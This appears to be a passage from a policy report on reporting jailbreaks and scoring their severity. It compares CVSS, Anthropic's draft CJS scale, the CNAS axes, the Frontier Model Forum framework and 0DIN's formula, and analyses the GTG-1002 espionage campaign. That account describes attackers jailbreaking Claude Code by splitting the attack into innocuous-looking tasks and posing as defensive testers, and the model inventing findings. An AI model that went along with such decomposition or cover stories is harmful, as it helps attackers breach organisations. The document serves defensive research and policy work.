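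The public version can leave out quantities, key steps and the wording of the jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues, for example, describe their jailbreaks briefly and withhold the full templates to avoid helping attackers. Readers then have to trust whoever saw the original. A reporter can reduce doubt by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete file, a short code that would change if anybody edited it. A matching fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was published, so it doesn't replace a clean repeat.

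Harmless stand-in tasks avoid much of the danger. Souly and colleagues chose forbidden questions that anyone with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, so publishing a model's answers would reveal little. Nikolić and colleagues used questions that were entirely harmless.

A harmless stand-in question can mislead researchers if the safeguards treat it differently from a dangerous one. A classifier may let a disguised biology exam question through and still block a disguised question about a weapon. To address this, Zhu and colleagues used 25 harmful prompts to measure how often the classifier failed to block an exchange, and ordinary science questions to measure how much accuracy the model lost. This meant nobody had to check whether a weapons recipe was correct. However, the method assumes that a jailbreak reduces accuracy as much on dangerous questions as on harmless ones,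 which nobody can confirm without testing some dangerous ones.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a tester sends a model the same forbidden request 200 times, using the same jailbreak in a new conversation each time. The model refuses 188 times and answers 12 times. Experts judge 3 of the 12 answers correct.

The model answered in 6% of attempts, and 25% of those answers were correct, so it gave a correct answer in 1.5% of attempts. A headline that says the jailbreak "works 25% of the time" is therefore false. If the tester published only the three correct answers, readers might think it worked every time.

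| Claim | Do the results support it? |
|---|---|
| The jailbreak can get an answer to this request | Yes |
| The jailbreak, and not persistence, caused the answers | Only if the plain request did worse over a similar number of attempts |
| The model can give a correct answer under the jailbreak | Yes, if the experts are right |
| About 1.5% of attempts give a correct answer | Roughly, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3% |
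| It is a universal jailbreak | No, because the tester tried only one request |
| The model is safe because 98.5% of attempts failed | No, because an attacker can try again |
| The answers give attackers something new | No, because that requires a comparison with other models and tools |
| Criminals are using the jailbreak | No, because that requires evidence about real attackers |

The way the tester counts requests can change the result even more. Many studies report the share of requests that succeeded at least once. By that measure, the tester's success rate is 100%, because the tester tried only one request and it eventually worked. If the tester had made ten attempts at each of 20 requests, three correct answers would give a rate of 15% if they were to three different requests, but 5% if they were all to the same one.

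Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the evidence often doesn't support conclusions drawn from comparing jailbreak success rates. A technique with a published rate of 60% could be weaker than one with a rate of 5% if the first technique's inventors allowed more attempts or counted worse answers as successes.

The low rate per attempt would not necessarily protect anyone. Nguyen and colleagues give the standard formula for the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts, each with probability p:

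chance = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1.5%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 78% chance of getting at least one correct answer. But three quarters of the answers are wrong, and the attacker may not know which ones to trust. Someone who wants attack software can run each program to see if it works, but testing instructions for a chemical weapon would be much harder and more dangerous. The many refused attempts also give the developer a chance to notice the attacker through monitoring.

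If an automatic grader wrongly accepted 5% of the 197 failures, it would add about ten false successes to the three real ones. The error rate would probably be lower here, since plain refusals are easy to recognise, but even three mistakes would double the apparent success rate.

### The burden on the person reporting

One objection to this standard is that it makes honest people produce the material that safeguards exist to prevent. The tester in the example has three correct answers to a dangerous request and has shown them to experts. Stopping after the first answer would have produced less dangerous material, but also less evidence.

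The problem is most serious for sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues warn that possessing or submitting such evidence may be illegal, even for someone reporting a flaw. They compared 12 reporting systems and credit only one with guidance on such material. Reviewers should not ask for complete outputs in these cases. Longpre and colleagues' own reporting tool doesn't accept them and directs people to the appropriate authorities.

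Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) note in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teamers can also suffer psychologically from exposure to harmful content. The developer may mistake a tester's hundreds of attempts to get a weapons recipe for a criminal's and close the account. A hobbyist is also unlikely to know a virologist who can check an answer.

Paperwork can discourage people from reporting. The forms that Longpre and colleagues studied have between 7 and 53 fields. Researchers who file reports wanted simple forms, while the organisations that receive the reports wanted more detail.

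These are good reasons to divide the work, but they don't make a weak report stronger. The person who finds a jailbreak can usually supply the prompts, the model and settings, an honest count of attempts, and just enough output to show that a safeguard failed. The developer has the usage records and can hire experts, so it can better repeat the test and judge the content. Until someone does, the reporter should claim only that the model answered a request it was supposed to refuse.

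This arrangement makes it easy for the developer to avoid embarrassment by leaving the content unchecked and then saying that nobody has shown any harm. A developer that declines to check an answer shouldn't claim it was harmless. A reporter who suspects that the developer is avoiding the check for this reason could take the finding to a government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute or CAISI.

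## How severity is scored

Once experts have confirmed what a jailbreak produced, the developer has to decide how quickly to act. A security team with a hundred valid reports can't treat them all as emergencies. The officials who heard about Amazon's finding had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Software companies have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of security flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of a separate scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

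### Why CVSS fits jailbreaks badly

An analyst scores a flaw under CVSS version 3.1 by making eight basic judgements. Four describe how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complicated it is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link. The fifth is whether the attack crosses a security boundary. The last three rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

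Suppose someone with an ordinary account jailbreaks a chatbot into writing ransomware. Like other jailbreaks that only produce text, this one harms neither the service nor anyone's data, so the analyst enters "none" for all three kinds of harm. The CVSS formula then gives a score of 0 no matter how easy the attack was, the same score it would give a jailbreak that produced a crude joke.

An analyst could instead treat the forbidden answer as confidential and rate the loss of confidentiality as high. The ransomware jailbreak would then score 6.5, which counts as medium. But a jailbreak that explained a flaw every scanner already detects would get the same score, because the formula doesn't include whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

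Analysts can disagree this much about ordinary software too. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, has published a comparison of two assessments of one flaw from 2021. According to one assessment, the attack required action from a victim, crossed a security boundary and leaked some information. According to the other, none of these was true.

CVSS has also disappointed many of its users. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security practitioners, notes that a CVSS score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. It cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. A scale for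 jailbreaks could easily disappoint its users too if they treat its score as a complete measure of risk.

CVSS can still be useful for AI products. It worked well enough for the Copilot flaw that Varonis found, which Microsoft scored at 8.8, because the attack leaked a victim's data.

### The four axes of Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes, two for what an attacker gets and two for how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

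| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or speeds experts up significantly, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
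| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt works on the first or second try, and the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is the hardest of these to judge, because it depends on what attackers could already do. Anthropic's examples of existing tools include scanners, public collections of attack code, and fuzzers, which are programs that feed unusual input to software until something breaks.

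The quality of the output also affects the gain. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws in a program and only five are real. A novice can't tell which five to pursue. An expert can, but checking the other 95 takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save. Anthropic would lower the score for such a model, which is a sensible use of the evidence from full outputs and expert checks.

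Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker has to know about prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes a specialist two days of careful prompting but produces an attack no human expert could have written would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. A one-line prompt that produces beginner-level malware would have the opposite scores.

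Discoverability is unusual because it partly depends on what the person who found the jailbreak does next. If a researcher reports a technique privately and later posts it on X, the score goes up, even though the model and the technique haven't changed. This makes sense for a measure of urgency, but it means that a developer has to revisit the score after assigning it.

### From four scores to one level

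If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessor stops there and records it as CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level from 0 to 4.

Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, which may be why it adds the scores. Adding points on a logarithmic scale means multiplying the quantities they represent. For example, if each point tripled the danger, a jailbreak that scored two points higher than another for gain and one point higher for breadth would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as dangerous. The tripling is hypothetical, since Anthropic gives no multiplier.

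Multiplication also helps explain why zero is treated specially. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, working on a thousand targets doesn't make it more severe. If the scores were added instead, a useless but well-known jailbreak could still get a high total from its points for breadth, ease and discoverability.

The sum can still produce odd results when the gain is small but not zero. A public, easy jailbreak that helps attackers slightly can get the same total as a secret, difficult one that helps them enormously. That may be reasonable if the total is meant to show what needs attention today, since criminals may already be using the public one, but it is less reasonable if the total is meant to measure how much harm a jailbreak could cause.

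Anthropic deals with this by allowing discretion in one direction. An assessor may raise the provisional level if the rubric seems to understate the real risk, but may never lower it. The draft gives three examples of reasons to do so:

- One output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way of blocking the jailbreak soon.
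- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other unresolved findings.

Active use by criminals isn't one of the four axes, although it affects how fast a developer should respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it has confirmed the severity, and its example is a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems. An assessor would presumably have to use discretion to account for active use.

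### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with three versions of a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then. The third is set today.

In the 2021 versions, the jailbreak gives an attacker something they could not have got any other way. Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4J Vulnerability?* reported that the flaw had received a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. The capability gain is therefore well above zero, so the assessor goes on to the other axes.

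In the present-day version, Log4Shell is public and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in each case, but attackers now have other ways of doing it. The capability gain is therefore zero, and the jailbreak is scored CJS-0 even if anyone can perform it with one prompt.

The example also shows why the draft needs discretion. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. If a trusted researcher discovered the jailbreak in 2021 and kept it secret, it would also score zero for discoverability. The total could then be low for a jailbreak that exposed one of the most dangerous flaws of the decade. This case fits Anthropic's first reason for raising a level almost perfectly.

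Log4Shell's CVSS score hasn't fallen with time, and it shouldn't, because CVSS rates the flaw itself, and a server that still runs the old software is as vulnerable as ever. CJS instead rates how much the jailbroken model adds to what attackers can already do with the flaw.

Real cases are rarely this clear. Between the two dates, there might be a period when two other models can find a flaw, but only in one attempt out of 20, or when an expensive commercial scanner detects it but free ones don't. An assessor would have to decide whether such tools count as widely available, and that decision matters a great deal when a score of zero ends the assessment.

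### Scoring the Amazon finding

Anthropic gave no CJS score in its account of the Amazon finding, so the two scores below are only illustrations. One assumes that other models could produce the same results, as Anthropic claims, and the other assumes that Fable 5's outputs went beyond what those models could do.

| Axis | On Anthropic's facts | If the outputs exceeded other models' |
|---|---|---|
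| Capability gain | Zero | Above zero, and high if the outputs would speed up experts |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above zero, because the technique exposed several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Moderate, because the request was simple but the researchers had to add several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Arguable |
| Result | CJS-0 | The assessor adds the scores and may raise the resulting level |

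Discoverability is arguable because the finding met the conditions for both the lowest and the highest score. A technique scores zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, as Amazon did in the first days after the discovery. But it gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public, and programmers routinely ask models to fix their code. The second condition should probably take priority, since somebody else could have typed the same request while Amazon kept it confidential. The wording became public anyway once Moussouris described it.

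Axios reported that Anthropic officials had cited the jailbreak's simplicity as a reason not to worry. Under the second scoring, that simplicity would have raised the score if the technique had given attackers anything new.

The rating therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain. The scale would not have settled the argument in June, because Anthropic and the government would still have disagreed about the capability gain score, but it would have narrowed their disagreement to a question they could test.

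Even then, a score of zero for the outputs might not apply to the technique, which the researchers had tried only on catalogued and planted flaws.

### A scheme for governments

Ben Hayum of CNAS proposed a different set of axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic first outlined its own. He wrote them for US officials, who would use them to decide how strongly to respond. CNAS gives the following axes:

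- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many prompts in one field, or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task as an agent.
- Unlocks are how dangerous the resulting content is, from material that is already available to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

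Three of these resemble axes in Anthropic's draft. Depth has no direct counterpart, although a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task would probably score high on ease of weaponization because the model does more of the work. A separate axis for depth makes it easier to describe cases like the UK AI Security Institute's Fable 5 jailbreak, which became deeper without necessarily becoming broader.

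Hayum doesn't assign points or say how to combine the axes. In particular, he doesn't tell assessors to stop if the jailbreak unlocks nothing new. The two schemes can therefore rank the same findings differently, as a pair of invented findings shows.

On a public forum, someone posts a prompt that gets a model to carry out long tasks in hacking, chemistry and several other fields. A freely downloadable model can already do the hacking tasks just as well. An expert team privately discovers another jailbreak that works only in single exchanges and only for one type of software flaw, but it lets the model find examples of that flaw that no other tool can.

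CJS rates the public prompt CJS-0 and ranks the private jailbreak above it. Under Hayum's scheme, the public prompt scores at or near the top for universality, depth and diffusion, and the private jailbreak scores higher only for what it unlocks, so an official could reasonably treat the public prompt as the more serious incident.

CJS is the better measure if the official wants to know whether hackers have become more dangerous this week. But a developer would be wrong to ignore the public prompt because of its score of zero. The prompt shows that the model's safeguards have largely failed, and it may also work on the developer's next, more capable model.

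### The industry framework of November 2026

By early November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's July draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

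| What the assessor judges | CJS | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How widely the technique works | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| How long a task it survives | No separate axis | Depth | No separate axis |
| How much effort it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis | Ease of deployment |
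| How easily attackers can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |

The Forum scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four axes. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works, without a redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It gets the top score for ease of deployment if a novice can use it to start an automated attack with little effort.

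Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, according to Tom's Hardware. The ceiling could prevent the odd result that Anthropic's sum allows, because it would limit how much being well known could add to a jailbreak's rating when the capability gain is slight.

The criterion for the top capability gain score seems less well chosen. A jailbreak gets that score if it makes a model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. But a jailbreak could do that to a small, weak model and still give attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, which qualifies it for a score of zero. An assessor would have to check for a zero first to avoid this contradiction.

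The Forum also says that a developer should handle a jailbreak scored zero through its ordinary policies and standard security ratings, and that a zero doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless. Without this clarification, an outsider who sees "informational" next to a working jailbreak could easily think nobody needs to fix it.

These rules may still change. Kumari's *Explained* (2026) reports that the Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December. The Forum advised people not to rely on the ratings in the meantime. The release suggests that the largest developers broadly agree on what to measure, but it isn't evidence that they score real findings the same way.

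### When the baseline moves

Both industry schemes compare a jailbreak with whatever else attackers can use at the time. The Frontier Model Forum had already called this "baselining challenge" an open question in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), it noted that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice.

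One developer's carelessness could become an excuse for everyone else's. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

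An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can jailbreak a different model for very little money. If that model can do the same job, a jailbreak of Fable 5 gives the attacker no new capability, and a low score is accurate because fixing the jailbreak won't stop the attacker.

This reasoning fails when every developer uses it at once. Suppose three companies release models that can write a kind of attack software no earlier tool could write, and somebody jailbreaks all three in the same week. Each company notes that the other two jailbroken models can do the same thing and scores its own jailbreak as zero. All three jailbreaks are then rated informational, even though attackers have gained a serious new capability.

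Anthropic's draft doesn't settle whether a competitor's jailbroken model belongs in the baseline. It refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could mean what a model does for any user or only after a jailbreak. In its review of Amazon's report, Anthropic also didn't say whether GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had answered without a jailbreak.

One remedy would be to exclude other jailbroken models from the baseline if their developers can still fix them. Another would be to score a technique that works on several companies' models as a single finding and compare it with the tools that existed before its discovery. Either would keep the sensible result for Log4Shell, because ordinary scanners detect it without a jailbreak.

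Because the baseline changes over time, assessors also need to date their scores and name the tools they compared. A level assigned in July may be too high by December if a new open model can now provide the same help. It could also be too low if a competitor has fixed the poorly safeguarded model that used to make the jailbreak redundant.

### Who does the scoring

The rule against lowering a level stops an executive from changing an assessor's CJS-3 to CJS-1 before a product launch. But it doesn't cover the scores that go into the level, so a developer who wants a low result only has to conclude that the capability gain was zero. Anthropic would have reached that conclusion about the Amazon finding, which was also the most convenient one for the company.

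The Resilient Cyber article argues that a scale owned by AI developers will face the same doubts as one that software vendors maintained for flaws in their own products. It favors a neutral body such as OWASP, which is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that covers much more than jailbreaks. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of that project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also represented among the founding members, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence without removing it.

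CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which have less commercial interest in the answer and could test several companies' models side by side. But the government might not explain its scores. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the administration had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating models' cyber risks but didn't plan to publish the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework uses anything like CJS.

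A fair argument for letting developers produce the first score is that they have the usage records and can run the jailbreak on their own models without delay. Software makers also often score flaws in their own products, and the NIST comparison shows how a second assessment can expose a questionable first one. The second assessor can do this only by seeing how the developer reached its score. For a score of zero, the assessor needs to know which models the developer compared, which prompts it used, how many attempts it made and how often each model succeeded. If those details are too dangerous to publish, the developer could give them to a government tester.

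### Small gains that add up

A scale that rates each jailbreak separately may miss their combined effect. Suppose an attack has ten stages, each of which takes a skilled person a day. An attacker has ten narrow jailbreaks, and each gets a model to complete a different stage. An assessor might reasonably rate each jailbreak as a small gain because it saves one day out of ten, even though together they let the model complete the whole attack.

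Anthropic's draft partly answers this. It counts speeding up experts as a capability gain, even if the jailbreak doesn't make anything newly possible. A single technique that works on all ten stages would score high for breadth. If there are ten separate techniques, the assessor can raise the severity level because they are worse in combination.

The draft tells the assessor to stop scoring a jailbreak once it scores zero, but doesn't make clear whether the assessor can still use discretion to raise the level. If not, ten jailbreaks that each look trivial will stay at CJS-0 even after somebody notices how well they work together. Anthropic could solve this by letting assessors reopen a zero score when a related finding arrives.

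Scale can also turn a small advantage into a large one. Tom's Hardware illustrates the Forum's score of zero with a jailbroken model that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals already sell this as a service, so the jailbreak adds little unless it produces a better attack than the user could buy. That reasoning holds for one attacker and one website, but if the model also made such attacks much cheaper, people who would never have paid for the service might start launching them. An assessor who looked only at the quality of the attack would miss this effect.

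### What the model is connected to

The same jailbreak can have very different consequences in different products. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems. According to Kumari, Microsoft similarly says people should judge an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access, not by the technique alone. In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute included in their list of open questions how to judge severity without knowing where a model is deployed, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

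None of the CJS axes covers this. In the cases Anthropic seems to have in mind, the attacker is the user and takes the model's output elsewhere to use against someone else, so the product matters less than the output. Anthropic would find it hard to do more because it usually doesn't know what its customers have connected to its models.

The customers do know, and could adjust the published level for their own systems. A bank whose model can move money might treat a CJS-1 as urgent. The Resilient Cyber article suggests this is unlikely, because most organisations never made the equivalent adjustments to their CVSS scores.

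### Biology and chemistry

CJS and the Forum's framework cover only cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to explain how to make a nerve agent would have no CJS level, although most people would find the answer at least as worrying as an exploit, and Anthropic trains separate classifiers for biological dangers.

Anthropic could score findings about weapons such as nerve agents on the same four axes, with textbooks instead of scanners as the baseline, but a moving baseline doesn't work well there. Once a software flaw is widely known, the software's maintainers can fix it, so the knowledge gradually becomes less useful to attackers. No patch can protect human bodies from a nerve agent. A widely known recipe may therefore be something a developer should never provide, even if it gives an attacker no capability gain over a library.

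Measuring the gain is also harder, because experts would have to compare recipes for a pathogen without trying any of them.

The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models that Mozilla started, does include these subjects. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, says that its scoring covers chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs and other categories. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the overall score is:

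score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested vendors, models and subjects on which the technique works. Fidelity measures how much of the prohibited content the model produces. In 0DIN's example, a technique that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95 out of 10.

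This formula rewards almost the opposite of what CJS measures. A technique that works on every vendor, model and subject and draws out complete answers would score 10 with 0DIN, but zero for capability gain if those answers are already in any university library. A technique that got a single model to reveal one new and deadly method would score poorly with 0DIN because it affected so few vendors, models and subjects. 0DIN's score is a reasonable guide to how many companies need to hear about a technique, but a developer deciding whether to shut down a model over a biological jailbreak would still need experts to judge what the answer added.

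## Reports of actual misuse

A severity score describes what an attacker could do with a jailbreak. To learn what attackers have done, defenders rely largely on misuse reports, which are published accounts of people using a model to do harm, usually written by the model's developer.

Even specialists can mistake a demonstration for an attack. The security company ESET thought it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware in criminal use, and named it PromptLock. According to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*, university researchers had written it as a prototype. The program contained plain-language instructions, which an OpenAI model running on the same computer turned into malicious scripts. PromptLock was good evidence that criminals could build such a program, but not that any had.

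### What defenders expect from a threat report

Security companies have published reports on hacking groups for many years, and the most practical thing readers have come to expect from them is a list of indicators of compromise. These are technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack, such as web addresses the attackers used or fingerprints of their files. If a report includes the fingerprint of a malicious file, a hospital's security team can search its own computers for that file the same afternoon.

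A description of the attackers' methods stays useful for longer than indicators, which go out of date when attackers move to a new address or alter a file. Many analysts match each step of an attack to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, so that two teams can tell whether they have seen the same behaviour. An attack specialist known as djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, also expects a report to include the attackers' tools, details of their phishing emails and advice for defenders.

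Analysts often say who they think was responsible. A phrase such as "high confidence" describes how sure they are, but readers need to see the analysts' reasons to judge whether that confidence is justified.

A security firm investigating a break-in usually starts with the victim's computers, whereas an AI developer starts with its own logs of what customers typed and what the model answered. These logs contain much better information for some parts of a conventional report than for others.

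| Part of the report | What a developer's logs can contribute | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Addresses from which attackers reached the model; attack code and server addresses that appear in the conversations | Traces on the victim's own network |
| Methods | A record of each request and answer | Work the attackers did by hand or with another company's model |
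| Attribution | Working hours, choice of targets, account details | The people behind false accounts |
| Success of the attack | The model's account of what it obtained | Confirmation from the victim |

Security firms outside the AI developers have trouble confirming that an attacker used a model. In October 2025, the security company Volexity reported with "a high degree of confidence" that a hacking group was using language models. According to The Stack, Volexity inferred this from the group's nonsensical decisions, the pace of its work and the variety of its campaigns, and admitted that no single piece of evidence could prove it. A developer can look up whether someone used its model, but it may know much less than an outside firm about what happened to the victim.

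### The GTG-1002 campaign

These limits matter for Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report on an operation it detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Over ten days, it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

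News outlets both overstated and understated the attack's success. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by reporting that Anthropic claimed at least 30 organisations were breached, while heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic ultimately prevented the attack.

The attackers built a software framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The framework connected the model to ordinary open-source hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and told the model it was helping with defensive tests. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic called these tactics jailbreaking.

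A typical break-in went through these steps:

1. Claude scanned the target's systems and looked for a weakness.
2. It wrote code to exploit the weakness, tested the code and reported the results.
3. A human operator reviewed the report and approved the attack.
4. Claude broke in, collected passwords and tried them on other systems, with human approval for the most sensitive ones.
5. It copied data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service.
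6. The operator decided which data to take away.

In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator worked for two to ten minutes. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. The role-play worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

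### How much the model did by itself

Anthropic's most quoted claim is that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people intervening at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign. It based this partly on the operation's speed, since at its peak it sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which nobody could do by hand. The attackers also gave the model far more data than it wrote back, so Anthropic concluded that the model was analysing stolen material and not just explaining things to a person.

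The first version of the shorter post put the speed at thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day. The original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more, a serious mistake in a number meant to show how automated the attack was. The corrected figure still shows that software was sending the requests. It doesn't show how many of the decisions came from the model, because the attackers' framework could also send requests at that speed.

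The percentage is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't define the unit of work. If an operator spent ten minutes on a task that took the model four hours, the human share of the time would be 4%. But people chose the targets, approved the move to an active attack and decided what to steal, so their share of the important decisions was much larger.

The percentage also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the system. He called the operation the most autonomous misuse the company had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that similar work would have taken a team of about ten people. This estimate is probably more useful than the percentage for describing what the attackers gained, though Anthropic hasn't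 published how it arrived at the number of people.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. According to heise online, he asked why the models would give attackers 90% of what they wanted. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* adds that he wanted to see logs. His request was reasonable, but Anthropic's figure of 80-90% is the share of the work the model did, not how often it succeeded, so the model could have done much of that work badly.

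Anthropic's evidence suggests this happened. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. A model this unreliable could still be useful to a group that attacks about 30 organisations and needs only a few successes.

Some experts took the report seriously but thought it left questions open. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which standard tools could have done just as well. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it was clear from the report that tools like Claude give attackers more speed and scale. She was less sure that this would lead hackers to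 prefer language models to other automation, given the models' limitations.

### The missing indicators

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002 and didn't name any of the open-source tools. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. djnn asked how a computer emergency team was supposed to identify an AI agent on its network.

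Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open models of its own, so LeCun had an interest too. Anthropic did use the report to recommend AI for cyber defence, but a company's motive for publishing a case doesn't show whether the case is real.

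Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with the company, but hadn't wanted to release them to the public. If so, Anthropic had the evidence that the critics found lacking.

If Beaumont was right that existing tools already detect the techniques, many defenders could manage without a new list of addresses. But without one, a chemical manufacturer that had not received the information from Anthropic could not check whether this group had visited its network. Independent researchers also couldn't compare the traces with their own records of earlier attacks, which is one of the few ways to test such a report without seeing the logs.

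SC Media cautioned at the time that full verification is often slow, because victims have to finish their own investigations and governments coordinate before publicly blaming anyone. Such delays are a good reason not to treat a few weeks of silence as proof that Anthropic was wrong, and a reason for developers to publish whatever others can check in the meantime.

### The attribution to China

Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but gave almost no reasons in its report. Klein later gave several. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The operators mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he could not disclose.

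Activity during office hours is weak evidence, since anyone can fake that schedule and millions of people share it. The overlap with earlier groups could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't assess it without the indicators. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

Saade and the security researcher known as The Grugq both wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model. Saade thought they would have been better off building their own, and suggested that they wanted Anthropic to notice them, as a message to Washington. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the attackers thought Claude was the best tool and expected their cover story to last longer than it did.

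### A withdrawn paper on AI-driven ransomware

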